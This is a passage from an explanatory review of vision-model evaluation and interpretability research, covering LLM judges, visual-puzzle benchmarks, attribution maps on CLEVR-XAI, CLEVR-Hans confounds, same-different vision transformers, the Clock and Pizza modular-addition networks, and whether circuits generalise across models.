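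Opus and Sol, however, answered almost equally well whether or not the judge marked their descriptions correct. These models may have seen details that they left out of their descriptions, or the judge may have been too strict about harmless omissions. The method therefore does not reliably show when these two models misread a picture, and some of their errors after "correct" descriptions may be misreadings that the judge missed. Each model made only about 20 such errors, so a few misjudged descriptions would matter, and human checkers agreed with the judge on 92 to 94 percent of these two models' descriptions.

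An unchecked judge can be much less reliable. In *VERIFY*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025) had three language models rate the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 on 40 visual puzzles. The average ratings ranged from 6.4 to 8.4 out of 10, although o1 had solved only six of the puzzles.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also gave three of the models the correct descriptions along with the pictures. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on sequences rose from 38 to 67 percent, while GPT-4o gained only 2 to 6 points and still missed 10 to 17 percent of each type of puzzle. GPT-4o's remaining errors are better evidence of faulty reasoning, because the descriptions supplied the relevant facts. Qwen's gain is harder to interpret, since a model may reason better from text.

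### Which failures have disappeared?

Early in 2025, Bi and colleagues reported that the best model solved 21.7 percent of their puzzles from Chinese civil service exams, less than the 25 percent expected from guessing. On *VRIQ*, which takes some of its abstract puzzles from similar exams, o3 scored 33.8 percent without tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.3 percent at the same "medium" reasoning setting. Sol solved 85 percent of the abstract rotation puzzles, and o3 solved 42 percent. With a tool for cropping and rotating images, o3 solved 68 percent, so some of its errors came from limits on how it could inspect the picture.

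Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (28 September 2026), testing GPT-6 Astra and five other leading systems on 55 benchmarks. The table shows some of the scores in percent.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Next best system | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with pictures | 92.5 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| Spatial relations in flat images | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.8 |
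| Spatial relations in 3D or across views | 89.6 | 77.2 | 94.1 |
| Visual logic | 81.1 | 67.5 | 87.0 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 80.3 | 94.0 |

The best models have closed the gap with people in average accuracy on maths and flat spatial relations. In 2024, every model tested on *DynaMath* averaged well below the students. But because the new scores are averages, they do not show whether models still get some versions of a question right and others wrong. A model that gets 92.5 percent of versions right would get all ten versions right for 46 percent of questions if its results on the versions were independent, and for 92.5 percent of questions if success depended only on the question.

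Scores on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, have also risen. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), now archived, listed Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.6 percent. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89 percent. Questions that text-only models could answer had been filtered out of MMMU-Pro, yet Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 got 48 percent right without the images and 76 percent with them. A score near 90 percent therefore reflects knowledge of the subjects as well as vision.

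Vision-language models still count worse than people do, and researchers continue to test their counting with pictures that contradict expectations. *ResVision* (November 2026) used the images of Vo and colleagues as one of its five benchmarks, including a question about a shoe logo with four white stripes.

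## Can looking inside a network settle what its answers leave open?

Two networks can give matching answers on every test item and still compute them in different ways. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) make this point about "same" and "different" in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*.

Researchers therefore also study a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. In probing, they train a simple classifier to read a property, such as an object's colour, from the activations. An attribution map scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the answer. In a causal intervention, researchers change some of the activations and check whether the answer changes as their explanation predicts.

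### How FiLM's values group

Perez and colleagues plotted the scales and shifts that a six-block FiLM model computes for 3,000 random CLEVR questions, placing similar sets of values close together. In the first block, the values grouped by attribute, so questions that ask for a colour were near questions that compare two colours. In the last block, they grouped by operation, with comparisons of shape, size and material together and questions that ask for an attribute in a separate group. Perez and colleagues concluded that FiLM works from low-level to high-level processes.

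The plot is weak evidence for that. The values depend only on the question, so the plot shows how the model encodes questions, not what it then does with the image. Questions about colour also tend to share the word "colour", which could explain some of the grouping.

Interventions were more informative. When Perez and colleagues replaced every shift in a trained network with its average over the training set, accuracy fell by only 1.0 point, but doing the same with the scales lowered it by 65.4 points. Yet a network trained from the start with every scale fixed at 1 scored only 1.5 points lower than the original. The original network therefore relied heavily on its scales, even though the architecture can learn the task almost as well without them.

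They also tried arithmetic on the values. A network trained on CLEVR's Condition A has never seen a cyan cube. For "How many cyan cubes are there?", they added the values for cyan spheres and brown cubes, then subtracted those for brown spheres. This was possible for about a third of the questions in Condition B, and it raised accuracy on them from 71.5 to 80.7 percent. The network had therefore separated colour from shape to some extent, though it did not make full use of this when it processed questions in the ordinary way.

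### Do attribution maps mark the right object?

Attribution methods often produce different maps for the same answer, and with photographs it is hard to say which map is right. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used CLEVR's generator to get around this. They made 10,000 new images with a record of which pixels belong to which object. For 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", only one object matters, and the functional program identifies it. Their main score is the share of a map's total relevance that falls on that object:

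$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\text{relevance on the target object}}{\text{relevance in the whole image}}.$$

One relation network answered 98.2 percent of the simple questions correctly, and ten attribution methods were compared on those correct answers. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the answer's score back through the layers and divides it among the neurons that contributed, averaged 0.85. Grad-CAM, a popular method that enlarges a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, averaged 0.09 and reached only 0.29 even on large objects.

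The scores also depended on settings. Integrated gradients, which measures how the output responds as the image gradually replaces a blank one, scored 0.71 with a grey blank image and 0.27 with a black one. Arras and colleagues used the same simple questions to choose the best settings for each method, so the scores are probably higher than a user would get without such a test.

The comparison assumes that the network used the target object. If it had used a shortcut elsewhere in the image, an accurate map would have received a low score. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, whose answer is visible only on the object, and the results hardly changed, which makes the assumption plausible for this network.

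Other researchers had earlier reached nearly the opposite ranking by randomising a network's weights or training labels and checking whether the maps changed. Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation, one of the better methods on CLEVR-XAI, failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that altering the network distorted those results. But the two evaluations also measure different things, since a map can depend closely on what a network has learned without closely matching the location of the object in the question.

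### A confound that a map cannot name

Even a perfect map shows only where the relevant pixels are. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built a dataset in which location is not enough to tell what a network has learned. In CLEVR-Hans3, a network sorts CLEVR scenes into three classes. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in the training and validation images but randomly coloured in the test images. The second class has a similar confound, a small sphere that is always metal in the training and validation images, and the third has none. Another version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes, four of them confounded.

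A map that highlights the grey cube fits both the intended rule and the shortcut, because the cube's shape and colour are in the same place. Stammer and colleagues therefore compared a convolutional network with a model that first lists the objects and their attributes, then classifies the list. An attribution method can score "grey" and "cube" separately in that list. They also retrained each model with a penalty for explanations that did not match the class rules. The table gives accuracy in percent.

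| Model | Hans3, validation | Hans3, test | Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 84.5 |
| Same, with corrected maps | 99.7 | 70.8 | 89.3 |
| Object-list model | 98.6 | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Same, with corrected attributes | 100 | 91.3 | 95.0 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, the corrected maps pointed to the right objects, but the convolutional network still made almost as many mistakes. Correcting the maps did help on CLEVR-Hans7, and correcting the attributes helped on both datasets.

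The drop in accuracy from validation to test had already shown that something was wrong, and the internal evidence helped identify the attribute responsible. Stammer and colleagues tested this by penalising the object-list model whenever it used the colour grey, whatever the class. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0 to 83.5 percent, which is good evidence that grey had caused the errors there. But accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 percent, so the other two must have lost about 13 points on average. Results also varied a lot between runs.

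### How vision transformers compare two objects

Tartaglini and colleagues showed that a CLIP-pretrained Transformer can learn a same-different relation that carries over to new kinds of object. Lepori and colleagues then investigated how such networks do it. In their simpler task, an image contains two objects, which count as the same only if they match in both shape and colour. In the harder task, an image contains two pairs of objects, and the network must judge whether both pairs show the same relation, so two "different" pairs count as a match. Transformers pretrained with CLIP or DINOv2 scored at least 97 percent on both tasks.

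A vision transformer divides the image into square patches, and units called attention heads move information between them. Lepori and colleagues measured where each head's attention went in 1,000 images. In the first half of the CLIP model's layers, attention mostly stayed within an object. Attention between the two objects peaked in layer 6 in the simpler task. In the harder task, it peaked in layer 5, and attention between the two pairs peaked later. The researchers call the within-object phase a perceptual stage and the phase of attention between objects and pairs a relational stage.

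Attention patterns show where information could flow, but not what that information is. To identify it, the researchers looked for the part of an object's activations that encodes its shape. They took an image of two objects that differed only in shape and replaced that part of one object's activations with values from another image, so that the two objects should match. When they did this in the early layers, the network's answer changed to "same", and the equivalent change worked for colour. From layer 5 on, the interventions no longer worked.

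They then gave both objects values that belonged to no real shape or colour. The comparison worked best with sums of two real sets of values, worked less well with blends, and failed with random numbers. The network had therefore not simply memorised particular objects, but it could not compare arbitrary values.

Probing alone can mislead because a probe can find information in a layer where changing that information does not reliably change the network's answer. In the harder task, a probe could classify pairs as "same" or "different" from layer 5 onwards. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with the opposite judgment, the network's decision changed reliably at layer 5 but not in deeper layers.

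Networks trained from random weights did not have two clear stages. If the stages matter, encouraging them during training should help. Lepori and colleagues tried two extra training objectives, one that rewarded separate representations of shape and colour and one that rewarded attention in the expected order. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "new" marks combinations of shape and colour that were not in training.

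| Extra objective | Two objects | Two objects, new | Two pairs | Two pairs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 76.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6 | 86.1 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Order of attention | 93.9 | 92.3 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Both | – | – | 94.1 | 77.4 |

Either objective was enough for the simpler task, but the harder task needed both. This result supports the two-stage account more strongly than the attention patterns do, because the objectives followed from the account and they helped. It doesn't show that every successful network must work this way. The first objective also gave the network labels for shape and colour, which may have helped for other reasons.

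### The clock and the pizza

A detailed account of one network may not apply to another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. They used 59 numbers, so there are only $59^2 = 3{,}481$ possible questions. If two networks answer all of them correctly, their answers cannot distinguish them.

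Earlier work had found a network that places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a fixed step. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways of adding numbers represented like this.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, because

$$\cos(wa + wb) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$

and a transformer's attention mechanism can multiply.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

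$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. It can do this with absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One network got 32.8 percent of sums right when limited to one circle, and 91.4 percent with three.

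The two algorithms also give different scores to the correct answer. In Clock, the score does not depend on how far apart the two numbers are. In Pizza, it is multiplied by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, so it is lower for numbers that are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance. If $L_{ab}$ is the score of the correct answer for $a$ and $b$, it is

$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of the standard deviation of } L_{ab} \text{ among pairs with } b-a=d}{\text{standard deviation of } L_{ab} \text{ among all pairs}}.$$

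$q$ is 0 if the distance fully determines the score and close to 1 if it makes no difference. An ordinary transformer had a $q$ of 0.85, which suggests Clock. A transformer whose attention was fixed, so that it could not multiply in this way, had a $q$ of 0.17, which suggests Pizza.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention strengths between these extremes. Pizza was more common when attention was weak and Clock when it was strong. The boundary between them was fairly sharp and moved as the networks got wider. But the two algorithms describe only a minority of the trained networks, because only 34 percent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles.

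Later researchers have disputed that there are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined whole groups of related neurons together in a Clock network and a Pizza network from the original study. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave very similar results with either kind of attention. The researchers conclude that both kinds use the same algorithm and that Clock, as originally described, does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also fits both to a single, more abstract procedure.

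The gap between 0.17 and 0.85 is still unexplained. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail an "algorithm" includes, since two networks can follow the same general steps but carry out one of them differently.

### Do internal explanations carry over?

Much of this research looks for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that circuits are appealing because describing what a network represents at one point leaves out how its parts interact. But according to *Position* (2026), researchers who find a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium, in a copy trained with another random seed or at an earlier stage of training.

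Researchers have checked this on Pythia, a family of language models available in several sizes and trained from several random seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that copies of the smallest model learned to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words in much the same way over time, but the attention heads most responsible were in different layers. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, reports that heads that attend to the previous word or word fragment also developed in much the same way across seeds, but their positions were less consistent. A claim about what a component does may therefore hold for another copy even if the component is in a different place.

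Changing the data can also change the circuit that researchers find. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, using sets of words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one set of words also worked for the others, and repeated searches with the same set also gave different circuits. The search seems to pick one of several interchangeable sets of connections, so different circuits don't necessarily mean that the models process rare and common words differently. The same methods did detect a difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules, so the negative result was not simply due to the methods being unable to detect differences.

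Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed the usual causal tests. Internal analysis therefore has a problem much like underspecification, in that many explanations fit the evidence equally well.

The results also depend on the choice of unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components recur across examples of a task but overlap heavily with the circuits for other tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from one example to the next.

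A flexible method for matching activations to an algorithm can also do some of the computation itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) used such a method and found a perfect match to a chosen algorithm in three of five copies of a Pythia model. One of the two copies without a perfect match had never learned the task.

### Predicting behaviour on new data

One way to choose between internal explanations is to check their predictions about behaviour that nobody has tested yet. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of transformers on simple tasks in which several rules gave perfect in-distribution accuracy. Attention patterns on in-distribution data were enough to predict which rule each network would follow out-of-distribution.

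A pattern can predict a rule without producing it. When the researchers disabled some of the predictive patterns, they found that these had been suppressing the rule. Causal evidence can make predictions more reliable, though. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether language models would answer correctly on out-of-distribution inputs. Activations with a known causal role in the answer predicted this better than activations chosen without regard to their role.

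Damage should also affect Clock and Pizza networks differently. With only one circle left, a Pizza network should fail on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on that circle, while a Clock network's accuracy should not depend on the distance between the numbers. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, accuracy fell to zero at particular distances in the network they had identified as Pizza, but did not depend on distance in the other network. This difference is evidence that the two networks use different algorithms.
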